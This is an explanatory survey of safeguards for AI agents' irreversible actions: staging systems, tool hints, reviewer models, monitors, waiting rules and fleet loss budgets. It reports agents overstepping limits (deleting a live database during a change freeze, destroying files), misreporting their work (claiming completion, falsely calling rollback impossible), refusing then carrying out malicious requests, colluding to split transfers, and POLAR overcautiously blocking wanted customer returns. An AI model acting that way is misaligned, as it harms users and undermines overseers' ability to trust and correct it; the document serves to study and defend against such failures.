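Until a task passes Cordon's checks, the agent's work has no lasting effect. Cordon applies changes to files in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox, along with their recipients and any approvals they still need. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the links, the changed files and the outbox together against a set of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised recipient, and untrusted input may not justify a change to a sensitive file. If the task passes, Cordon moves the changes to the real files and releases the messages.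 Otherwise, it discards the shadow copy and cancels everything in the outbox.

A crash while Cordon is releasing messages can leave it unclear whether a message went out, the same problem as a lost reply from an airline. Cordon resends such a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It keeps a record so that a person can resolve the case.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent was about to do something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the harm took effect in all 45 workflows, but Cordon stopped them all before commit. Existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes (closed environments for running code), stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards.

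This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers built the workflows and adapted the existing defences themselves. They produced the 45 cases by crossing nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so they tested each defence on only five cases and on its own, whereas a company would normally use several together. The rules that Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation. A perfect score therefore shows that Cordon enforces its own rules reliably, but it is much weaker evidence of how Cordon handles harm that the rules don't describe.

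All 45 workflows were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have scored just as well. To address this, Chen and colleagues also used two standard sets of harmless tasks, on which agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one set, and 100% either way on the other). They don't report how many unnecessary approvals Cordon requested in those tasks. Its rule about secrets could produce many, because a harmless sentence about the outage is also derived from a log that contains a key.

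The shadow copy is probably the most convincing part of the system. Chen and colleagues scripted five failures and ran each three times. Cordon undid the damage in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could then continue in all 15 trials. The usual Git command for resetting files left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. When Git's clean-up command was added, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because of file permissions that Git doesn't restore.

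A shadow copy might also have saved the developer who lost 48,218 files in September. Cordon runs commands in a copy of the working folder and lets them write only there, so a script that followed a link out of the copy should have failed. However, the prototype runs on macOS and Linux, and the accident happened on Windows. Cordon can also abort a task that deletes more files than a set limit, but that rule would have been less useful because the job called for thousands of deletions.

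Copying makes commands start more slowly in a large folder. On the risky workflows, the average task took 26 seconds without Cordon and 31 seconds with it when every approval request was granted. When the requests were refused, the average fell to 24 seconds because the tasks ended early.

### Who supplies the undo step

An email that is held back needs no undo, but a hotel reservation does, and the systems differ in where that undo comes from. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) does something similar for agents that analyse data. Kang and colleagues use their reversibility score in POLAR, a program that can refuse a call. They also describe STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services.

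| System | Who or what supplies the undo | When |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | A developer, in the adapter for each tool | Before the agent is used |
| Cordon | The system, by discarding the shadow copy | At abort |
| SagaLLM | The workflow, which pairs each step with a compensation | When the workflow is built |
| STRATUS | A separate undo agent, from a list of the actions taken | During the run |
| POLAR | A program, from a catalogue that a person wrote | Before each call |
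| Agentic Transaction | The author of a reusable skill, or the system by dropping the failed step | In advance, or after a failed check |

A developer who writes an undo in advance can test it before anyone needs it, but it covers only the tools the developer thought of. Discarding a shadow copy doesn't require planning for each tool, but it works only for files the system controls. An agent that works out an undo during the run can handle unexpected situations, but it has to get the undo right after something has already gone wrong.

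The four systems are also supported by very different kinds of evidence. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles, such as getting relatives home in time for Thanksgiving dinner, so no real booking had to be cancelled. They compared it with ordinary models mostly by describing errors in those models' schedules, and gave no success rates.

STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction. According to Kang and colleagues, it measures the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the repair or have the undo agent reverse it. This suits cloud services, where a program can often measure whether things have got worse. The same check would be harder to do for a letter to a client.

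Before each call that changes something, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call, and refuses the call if it finds none or if the sequence scores below 0.80. It doesn't carry out the reversal itself. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three simulated businesses. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, mainly for weaker models working for an airline. In the shop, POLAR blocked many returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

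Reversibility may not explain even the gains. When Kang and colleagues cut the airline catalogue so much that POLAR refused nearly every change, the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. Weak models may do less damage when more of their actions are blocked. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

The system in *Agentic Transaction* divides a data analysis into cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If the check fails, the system removes that cycle's changes from the workspace and its messages from the agent's memory, then tries again. Rewinding only one would leave the two mismatched. Part of the check uses the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. If the evidence from the data hardly changes the model's confidence in a piece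 of code, the code probably doesn't rest on that evidence, and the system retries.

Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement in data analysis over the best existing agents, including Claude Code. Encouragingly, the retries didn't get in the way of good work, but the result doesn't cover outside effects such as refunds or recalled messages. For these, they propose reusable skills with a built-in undo, though this is still largely a plan.

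### What staging cannot cover

All of these systems can hold back only the calls that pass through them. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database sent its request straight to the hosting company. An adapter around the official deletion tool would not stop an agent that can send the same request from a general command line. Cordon reduces the problem by blocking network access for commands unless a tool needs it, and then allowing only listed addresses. But a hosting company that the agent uses every day would probably be on the list.

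The systems also depend on correct labels, and when Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the emails, Atomix let 300 of 500 invalid ones through.

A harder limit is that the agent receives a "queued" note in place of a real answer. The note is enough for a confirmation email, because nothing else in the task depends on it. But suppose an agent has to email a supplier to ask whether a part is in stock, and order the part if it is. The email can't leave until the task commits, and the task can't commit until the supplier answers, so the agent would wait forever.

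The developer can split the job into two transactions, one for the question and one for the order. The email then goes out when the first commits, and nothing in the second can take it back. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend fairly small transactions in any case, each covering one phase of an agent's work instead of a long workflow. An agent that needs outside answers more often needs smaller transactions, so the final check can stop less of the job.

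An agent may also misread "queued" as "sent" and tell a customer that a confirmation is on its way. If the task then aborts, the confirmation is never sent. The harness should therefore also hold back the agent's final report until commit. Cordon does this in principle, because it counts the final output to the user as an external effect.

Reversible effects have the opposite weakness. The agent gets a real answer because the action has happened, so other people can see it before the task commits. Atomix can keep the other agents under its control from relying on an uncommitted reservation, but it can't keep that reservation from affecting the hotel's other guests, who may already have paid more because of it.

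Nor can Atomix release several irreversible actions as a single unit. Suppose a task ends with ten emails to ten companies, and each has a 1% chance of failing for good even after retries. Atomix sends them one after another and stops at a permanent failure. The chance that it sends at least one email but not all ten is:

0.99 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%

The first term is the chance that the first email goes out, and the second is the chance that all ten do. When some emails go out but not all, Atomix can only record which ones it sent and which one failed, so that a person can decide what to do. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software on the agent's side can fix this. The receiving services would have to let the agent reserve an action and confirm it later, which ordinary mail servers don't.

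### Whether an agent should undo its own mistakes

In *Remediation* (2025), Vanlightly doubts that an agent is well placed to undo its own mistakes, even though its context contains a full record of what happened. An agent that made a mistake because it misread the situation will probably misread it again when it tries to repair the damage.

Vanlightly's main example is an accident with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. It looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported that this part of the job was complete. When the user asked it to reverse the move, the agent looked for the files in a place where they had never been.

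In another accident that month, an agent from the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent can therefore be wrong about whether an action can be undone, as well as about what needs to be undone.

Chang and Geng found a related error in their planning tests. In one puzzle, a driver had to collect two friends from an airport before a wedding, and a traffic alert arrived at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, responded with a new plan in which the driver left for the airport at 1:05, even though the original plan had the driver reaching it at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed steps might cancel a booking it never made or leave a real one in place. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a log of completed actions outside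 the model, where later planning can't rewrite it.

The best reply to Vanlightly's doubt is that software outside the agent can undo its actions. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that saves a file's old contents before a file tool changes it, and keeps its own journal of what to restore for each turn. Ordinary code can then restore the files without relying on the model's account of them. Atomix likewise runs its compensations from its own records. Vanlightly similarly recommends recovery mechanisms that work independently of the agent.

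Separate code would probably have helped in the Gemini accident. If the failed command reported an error, a system like Atomix would have aborted the task without asking the model whether the command had worked. But the code can restore only what it has recorded. The harness in *L3M* can't undo code the agent has pushed to another server or a request it has sent to a website. A system that protected only the file tools would also miss files moved by a shell command, as Claude Code's checkpoints do.

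Code is also less useful for deciding what to undo. The June car booking raised no error that could trigger an abort, and someone would still have to choose between cancelling the car and cancelling the trip. A person or a second agent can make that choice from the log, without seeing the first agent's mistaken conversation, and then have code carry out the recorded cancellation. STRATUS gives the job to a separate agent. A second agent built on the same model may share some of the first one's weaknesses, but it doesn't start with the same mistaken account of what happened.

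*UndoBench* (2026) tests how well current agents can repair their own failures, separately from how well they can do the task. It uses 36 workflows and 36 faults from eight areas of business. In one kind of fault, a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. An agent that handles payments perfectly when nothing fails may then pay twice.

The accidents Vanlightly describes happened in mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Today's agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes and repair more of them. But saving a file before changing it takes very little effort, so developers have no good reason to rely on the agent's judgement for recovery where a saved copy would do.

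## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask before an irreversible step

An agent can restore a file from a saved copy, but it can't undo a sent email, an instant payment or the deletion of a file's only copy. Before an agent takes such a step, a person or program has to recognise that it is irreversible and then decide whether the agent should act, wait or ask.

### Labels written by the makers of tools

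The easiest approach is to let the maker of each tool label it. The Model Context Protocol, the standard many agents use to reach their tools, has offered four of these labels, called hints, since March 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists each hint and the default that applies when a maker leaves it out.

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What the agent's software can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
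| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is a second identical call harmless? | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Treat its output with suspicion |

The defaults are sensibly set for the worst case. But many makers leave the hints out, and not all software that runs agents respects the defaults.

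A bigger problem is that no hint indicates whether anyone can undo the action. The Model Context Protocol's software kit defines a non-destructive tool as one that only adds something. Sending an email only adds a message to an inbox, so a developer could honestly label a mail tool non-destructive. Moving a file to a trash folder might well count as destructive, even though the owner can reverse it for 30 days.

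Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their own reversibility classes and compared the result with the labels in their registry, which they had drafted with the help of AI. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%). No combination of hints can express "compensable", so all 13 tools with that label in the registry were among them. If a harness asked a person before every action rated compensable or worse, using the hints instead of the registry would make it stop asking for 20 tools and start asking for 41 others. But the registry is only a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 matched the reviewed rating. Some of the 118 differences are therefore probably due to mistakes in the registry, not in the hints.

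A maker can also lie in the hints, for example by labeling a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the protocol, clients should therefore distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server that sent them. A company can reasonably rely on the hints for tools it wrote itself.

### Rules that read the command

A label covers a whole tool, but the danger of a call often depends on its inputs. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by its worst effect, and lower the class only when the inputs match a narrow form that they consider safe. They treat any call they don't recognise as irreversible.

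Another of their rules tracks whether the agent has read any data during the session. Once it has, every call that could send data to an outsider counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when this rule would have made the agent ask a person. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded through an action that they could identify. The session rule would have made the agent ask before all 29 of these actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have made it ask before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, however, the session rule would have made the agent ask 1,904 times, before about 22% of all calls. The simpler rule would have made it ask almost as often.

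Rules work best on questions with a definite answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for correct syntax and for whether the program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking options against help texts, which are often incomplete. But a valid command can still do serious harm, and the checker would pass a correctly written command to delete a company's only database.

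Althoubi found that when an agent edits a file by line number and the file has shifted by one line, the edit damages the file 99.1% of the time without raising an error. Edits that quote the text to be replaced fail with an error and leave the file undamaged. A developer can prevent many silent errors by having agents quote the text.

### A second model as reviewer

Many decisions require too much judgement to be settled by fixed rules, so some developers have a separate model review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside its project. The reviewer judges nearly everything else before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving. Anthropic also removes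 the tools' results, where an attacker could hide instructions.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a call, it reviews that call again, reasoning at length. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
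|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overreaching actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Recognising an irreversible action may therefore be easier than working out whether the user authorised it.

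*Measuring the Permission Gate* supports this with a test of the same system on 128 prompts in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the reviewer because the fixed rules let them through. Among the actions the reviewer did see, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary use should produce far fewer misses, although people often give agents vague instructions.

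### Whether the agent notices by itself

An agent that reliably recognised irreversible steps would need fewer outside checks. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound task and either declines the flawed one or asks about it. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing can't score above 25%.

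The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing the damage. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed and reported the failure, leaving the traveller without a flight.

About half of the tasks only ask for information and change nothing, so 59.5% doesn't measure how well models spot irreversible steps. All 17 models now have successors, which probably do better. But Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so models that complete more tasks won't necessarily be better at holding back.

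*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports similar late warnings. In one test condition, Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, often cancelled a record even though another record also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the irreversible cancellation.

An agent may recognize in time that it should not take a step and still take it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that refused a malicious request in writing and began to carry it out a few steps later. The harness had treated the refusal as ordinary text and kept the loop running. A developer can fix this part of the problem by having the harness end the task, or at least block further changes, when the model refuses.

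### Rare actions and frequent alarms

In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls it sampled. Claude classified the calls from their context, and Anthropic could not tell whether an apparent payment was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes a lot of work reversible. Agents that handle bookings or customers' letters probably act irreversibly more often.

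Because irreversible actions are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 8 of 1,000 calls are irreversible, it flags about 7 of them along with 99 harmless ones, so only about one in 15 of the calls a person is asked to review is irreversible. If the detector wrongly flags just 0.4%, only about 4 of 11 flagged calls are harmless, and the person has much more reason to read each one.

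The agent's own questions add to the load, though they may be better targeted. In the same study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but nobody has shown that it asked at the right moments. Of its stops, 11% were to get approval before an action.

### Predicting the point of no return

Sometimes no single step is irreversible, but a series of them leads to a position from which every way forward ends badly. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a method from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, to detect such positions in advance. They define a margin *ℓ*, which measures how far the world is from failure, and calculate the best that the agent can still achieve:

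V(z) = max over strategies of (min over time of ℓ)

Here *z* is the situation as the agent knows it. If *V* is negative, no strategy avoids failure.

One of their examples shows how easily an agent can pass this point. A shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with seven items, at $209.99, $101.99, $68.50, $34.00, $23.95, $16.99 and $14.47. It may remove five before checkout, and only the final total counts. An unprotected agent removed the $68.50 item and then the $23.95 one. At that stage it could still have finished at $31.46, so *V* was 18.54. It then removed the $14.47 item. With two removals left, the best it could do was to drop the two most expensive items and keep the other two:

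34.00 + 16.99 = 50.99, so V = 50 − 50.99 = −0.99

The third removal had made failure certain, although the agent still had two moves. It finished at $118.98.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small model to estimate *V* from text and to take over with a recovery action when the agent's choice looks unrecoverable. A recovery action is needed because refusing to act isn't always safe, for instance when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. In a simulated driving test, the trained guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version given the exact position of everything. It wrongly rejected about 1% of the actions from which a recovery was possible, but approved 44% of the actions after which its own recovery failed. In the shopping test it kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, the same number as GPT-4o without special training.

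The method needs a simulator in which the guardrail can fail many times during training. Building one is feasible for shopping carts, but it would be much harder to build a trustworthy simulator of a client's reaction to a letter.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) instead predicts trouble from statistics. Like Cordon, it addresses data leaks in which each step looks innocent. After every step, its monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its latest action is reversible. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

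They then counted how often agents moved between levels in recorded runs. An agent at "mild" stayed there 74% of the time, rose to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that a mild-level agent commits a violation within two steps is therefore:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

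The monitor extends this sum over more steps, uses separate figures for each type of task, and intervenes when the result passes a threshold. In research and communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% when starting from the "mild" level and 97% from "elevated". In system administration and debugging tasks, it was below 5% from every starting level.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. The monitor's warning came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. If an agent takes a step every 5 seconds, that leaves about 18 seconds, just enough for a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to stop it.

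These results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Every communication run ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3% to 4% of the others. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set of 357 runs, with 12% false alarms, which is about as good as the real monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori also counted an email as a leak if the agent had read sensitive data earlier, even if the email contained none of it, so some of the violations were probably harmless. Their data support the simpler precaution of watching agents closely whenever they can both read private data and write to outsiders.

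### What waiting is worth

An agent that recognises a step as irreversible still has to decide whether to take it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice for environmental preservation in 1974, and Claude Henry did so for investment the same year. Suppose a developer can build on a natural area now or wait, and people may later learn how valuable the area is. That information can change the decision only if the developer has waited. The chance to use it gives waiting an extra value, which economists call option value. Building now is therefore worthwhile only if its expected advantage over leaving the area alone for good exceeds the option value. This holds even if the developer cares only about average results and not about risk.

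The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to delete an old storage volume. Suppose a correct deletion saves 30 euros. There is a 2% chance that somebody still needs the data, and the loss would then be 1,000 euros. If the agent deletes the volume at once, the average gain is:

0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 9.40 euros

A simple calculation of costs and benefits would therefore favour deleting it. But suppose that a week's delay, during which colleagues can object, would catch 80% of the errors. If the delay costs *c*, the average gain from waiting is:

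0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 − c = 25.40 − c

Waiting is worth 16 euros, the difference between 25.40 and 9.40, so it pays if the delay costs less than that. If a week's storage costs 1 euro, the agent should wait.

With *p* for the chance of an error, *q* for the share of errors that the delay catches and *L* for the loss, the agent should wait if:

p × q × L > c

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the rule often works with a rough guess. If waiting costs 1 euro, it is worthwhile in this example as long as at least one deletion in 800 is wrong.

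False alarms reduce the benefit of waiting. If colleagues also object to 10% of the correct deletions, each of these objections loses a saving of 30 euros. The average loss is 0.98 × 0.10 × 30 = 2.94 euros, so waiting is worth about 13 euros instead of 16.

### When waiting fails or does harm

The calculation depends on somebody checking the planned deletion during the wait. If the agent announces it in a channel that nobody reads, *q* is zero and waiting a week has no benefit. The same is true if the people who check can't recognise the error, for example because they have never heard of the volume and don't know whether another team needs it.

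Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose a hotel offers a room for 200 euros until midnight and will charge 260 afterwards. If a person would need until morning to approve the booking, the delay costs 60 euros. The same 2% chance of a 1,000-euro error has an expected cost of only 20 euros, so the agent should book. If the hotel also sells a refundable room for 210 euros, the agent should choose that instead, because the extra 10 euros lets it avoid the price increase and still cancel later.

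Delay does even more harm when a fault is spreading. Suppose a bug is corrupting 50 customer records a minute, and the agent can stop it by restoring the database to its state of ten minutes ago, which loses the latest orders. If the agent asks first and the answer takes 20 minutes, the bug will have corrupted another 1,000 records by then. Both restoring and waiting destroy data, so the designer should decide in advance what the agent does when nobody answers. The agent may be able to stop the damage first with a reversible step, such as switching the database to read-only.

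### Approvals, holds, trial runs and small batches

An agent can wait in several ways, which differ in the errors they catch and in what happens if nobody pays attention.

| Method | If nobody responds | Errors it catches well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | The action doesn't happen | Those visible in the request | People approve out of habit |
| Timed hold with a right to cancel | The action goes ahead | Those that somebody discovers in the meantime | It protects nothing if nobody looks |
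| Trial run without real effects | Depends on whether the harness requires a check | Wrong targets and amounts | The real run may differ |
| Small first batch | Depends on whether the harness requires a check | Those that affect most items | Rare errors, and actions that can't be divided |

Requiring approval is safer than a hold when the reviewer may be absent, as long as inaction does no harm. A hold interrupts people less, so it suits actions that are usually right and that several people have a chance to notice. A company could also combine the two, for example by holding a payment overnight and requiring approval only if a program finds something unusual about it.

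A trial run might have prevented September's accident, in which a script deleted 48,218 wanted files. A list of the files the script was going to delete would have had about 55,550 entries, but the old copy of the project held only 7,332 files. A program could have compared the two numbers instantly. However, the real run may have a different result from the trial if somebody moves a file in between.

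Acting on a small batch first lets the agent learn from real effects, which it can't do by waiting alone. Suppose an agent has to email new prices to 10,000 customers. It sends 100 emails first, and a person checks them and any replies. If a mistake affects every email, 99% of the customers never receive it. But if the mistake affects only one customer in 1,000, the chance that the batch contains a bad email is just 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The 100 emails also can't be unsent, so a small batch doesn't help if a single email could do serious harm, such as by revealing a patient's diagnosis.

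### How carefully people review

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, the automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected 6 that it had allowed.

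The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is fairly good evidence of fatigue, though part of the drop may be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

The catch rates make a large difference to what a review is worth. With a 2% chance of an error that costs 1,000 euros, and before subtracting delays and false alarms, the values are:

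| Reviewer | Errors caught | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the earlier example | 80% | €16.00 |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | €2.72 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | €1.00 |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 89% | €17.80 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 19% | €3.80 |

Anthropic sells auto mode, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so people who look after their own company's database are probably more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits an automatic reviewer better than the ambiguous tasks do.

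Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each mode. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, Anthropic gave the mode's reviewer more information about its surroundings, and the reviewer's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

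People do seem to read some questions properly. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. A plan appears once, before the work begins, and concerns something the user cares about. An agent that has to send ten emails would therefore do better to ask once about all of them than to ask about each one. The automatic reviewer can then check each email against the approved plan.

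### Choosing which actions to check

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three factors for deciding how much checking an agent needs.

- Stakes are how serious a failure would be. They are high for an agent that handles medical or financial data and low for one that schedules meetings.
- Reversibility is how easily people can correct a failure. Payments, deletions and messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
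- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses and combines tools freely and remembers earlier sessions needs more checking than one with a fixed procedure.

Stakes, reversibility and the breadth of an agent's affordances fit the rule for waiting quite well. The first two together determine the loss from an error, and wider affordances make errors both more likely and harder to catch. But these factors leave out the harm from delay, so an agent that considered only them would be as cautious about an expiring offer as about an old storage volume.

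Canonaco and colleagues suggest a more precise criterion for when to ask. The agent may act alone if some plan guarantees that it can return to the earlier state at an acceptable cost. Otherwise, it should consider asking a person. A shopping agent could then fill a cart freely but might have to ask before placing an order. If the criterion were taken literally, the agent would also ask about every irrevocable payment of two euros. With a 2% chance of error and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, checking such a payment saves about 3 cents on average, which is less than the cost of a few seconds of the reviewer's time.

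## Limits on the total irreversible loss from many agents

A company may reasonably let an agent make small purchases without asking anyone. But if the company runs fifty such agents and they all buy at the same time, the total can be far larger than anyone would have approved.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates $250,000 a day of irreversible exposure, the loss expected to remain after every available recovery. On an ordinary day, the agents stay well below that. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives every agent good reason to buy at once. If all fifty place the largest order they can, the company commits $2.5 million. Even if it later recovers three quarters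 of that, it loses $625,000.

No agent has broken a rule, and each order would pass a check on its own. Atomix and Cordon wouldn't catch the problem either, because they check whether one task is sound and don't add up losses across tasks. The company could divide its tolerance into fifty fixed shares of 5,000 dollars, but then an agent couldn't place an order above 5,000 dollars when it needed to, even on a day when the other forty-nine bought nothing.

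### How the irreversibility budget works

The irreversibility budget is a limit on the total loss that a company's agents may leave behind in a given period. A trusted program between the agents and their tools, the ledger, keeps a running account and handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. It identifies the kind of action from the tool and the service that the request goes to, and ignores any label the agent supplies. If it can't tell, it assumes the most expensive kind that fits.
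2. It prices the action by the loss left after refunds and other recovery, at the 95th percentile. In 95 of 100 such actions, the loss will be no higher than this price.
3. It tries to reserve that sum in the accounts of the agent, the workflow the agent belongs to, and the owner. If any of the three would go over its budget, the ledger refuses the action or refers it to a person.
4. It confirms the reservation when the action commits, or releases it if the agent cancels.

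An action may therefore go ahead only if, at every level:

reserved + committed + new charge ≤ budget

In their example, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the 95th-percentile loss is 52%. For a purchase of 15,000 dollars:

charge = 0.52 × 15,000 = 7,800 dollars

average loss = 0.25 × 15,000 = 3,750 dollars

Suppose the owner's account already holds 240,000 dollars of charges. The ledger accepts a 7,800-dollar purchase, bringing the total to 247,800. It rejects the next purchase of the same size, which would bring the total to 255,600, even if the agent proposing it hasn't bought anything that day. As with escrow for hotel rooms, the reservation prevents two agents from using the same remaining allowance.

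### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget in a simulation that used random numbers in place of language models and made no real purchases. Fifty agents ran for 1,000 time steps, called ticks. Each agent normally had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase per tick, but the chance rose to 5% for the 50 ticks after the price alert. That makes about 125 proposals during those 50 ticks and 24 in the rest of the run.

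When only single actions were checked, the fleet exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, and the average loss was 2.4 times the limit. With the budget, it stayed within the limit in every run, so the true rate of overruns is below 1.3% with 95% confidence. The average loss was 0.48 times the limit, because the amount charged to the budget for each purchase assumes a larger loss than most purchases cause. For example, 32 purchases of 15,000 dollars each together use 249,600 dollars of the budget but lose 120,000 dollars on average.

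With a thousand agents and checks only on single actions, the loss reached 12 million dollars, or 48 times the limit. The multiple is this high partly because the researchers kept the limit at 250,000 dollars while making the fleet twenty times larger. If a company raised its limit in proportion to its fleet, its loss would probably still be about 2.4 times the limit (48 divided by 20).

The budget's perfect record is also partly a result of the set-up, since the ledger allows nothing past the limit and the amounts it charged for actions were correct in these runs. But it did limit the loss when colluding agents split a transfer of 1.5 million dollars into many small ones. Checks on single actions let the full amount through, while the ledger let through 459,000 dollars however finely the attackers split the transfer, because splitting a sum doesn't reduce the total charge.

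### The stopping distance of a circuit breaker

The simulation also included a simpler safeguard, a circuit breaker that halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the limit. The total loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were observed instantly and 2.2 times the limit when they were observed fifty ticks late.

This is a direct measurement of stopping distance, although a simulated one. If the first purchase beyond the limit counts as the first wrong action, the stopping distances are:

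- instant observation: 0.03 × 250,000 = 7,500 dollars
- fifty-tick lag: 1.2 × 250,000 = 300,000 dollars

Even the instant breaker overshoots a little, because it reads a loss only after the purchase has gone through.

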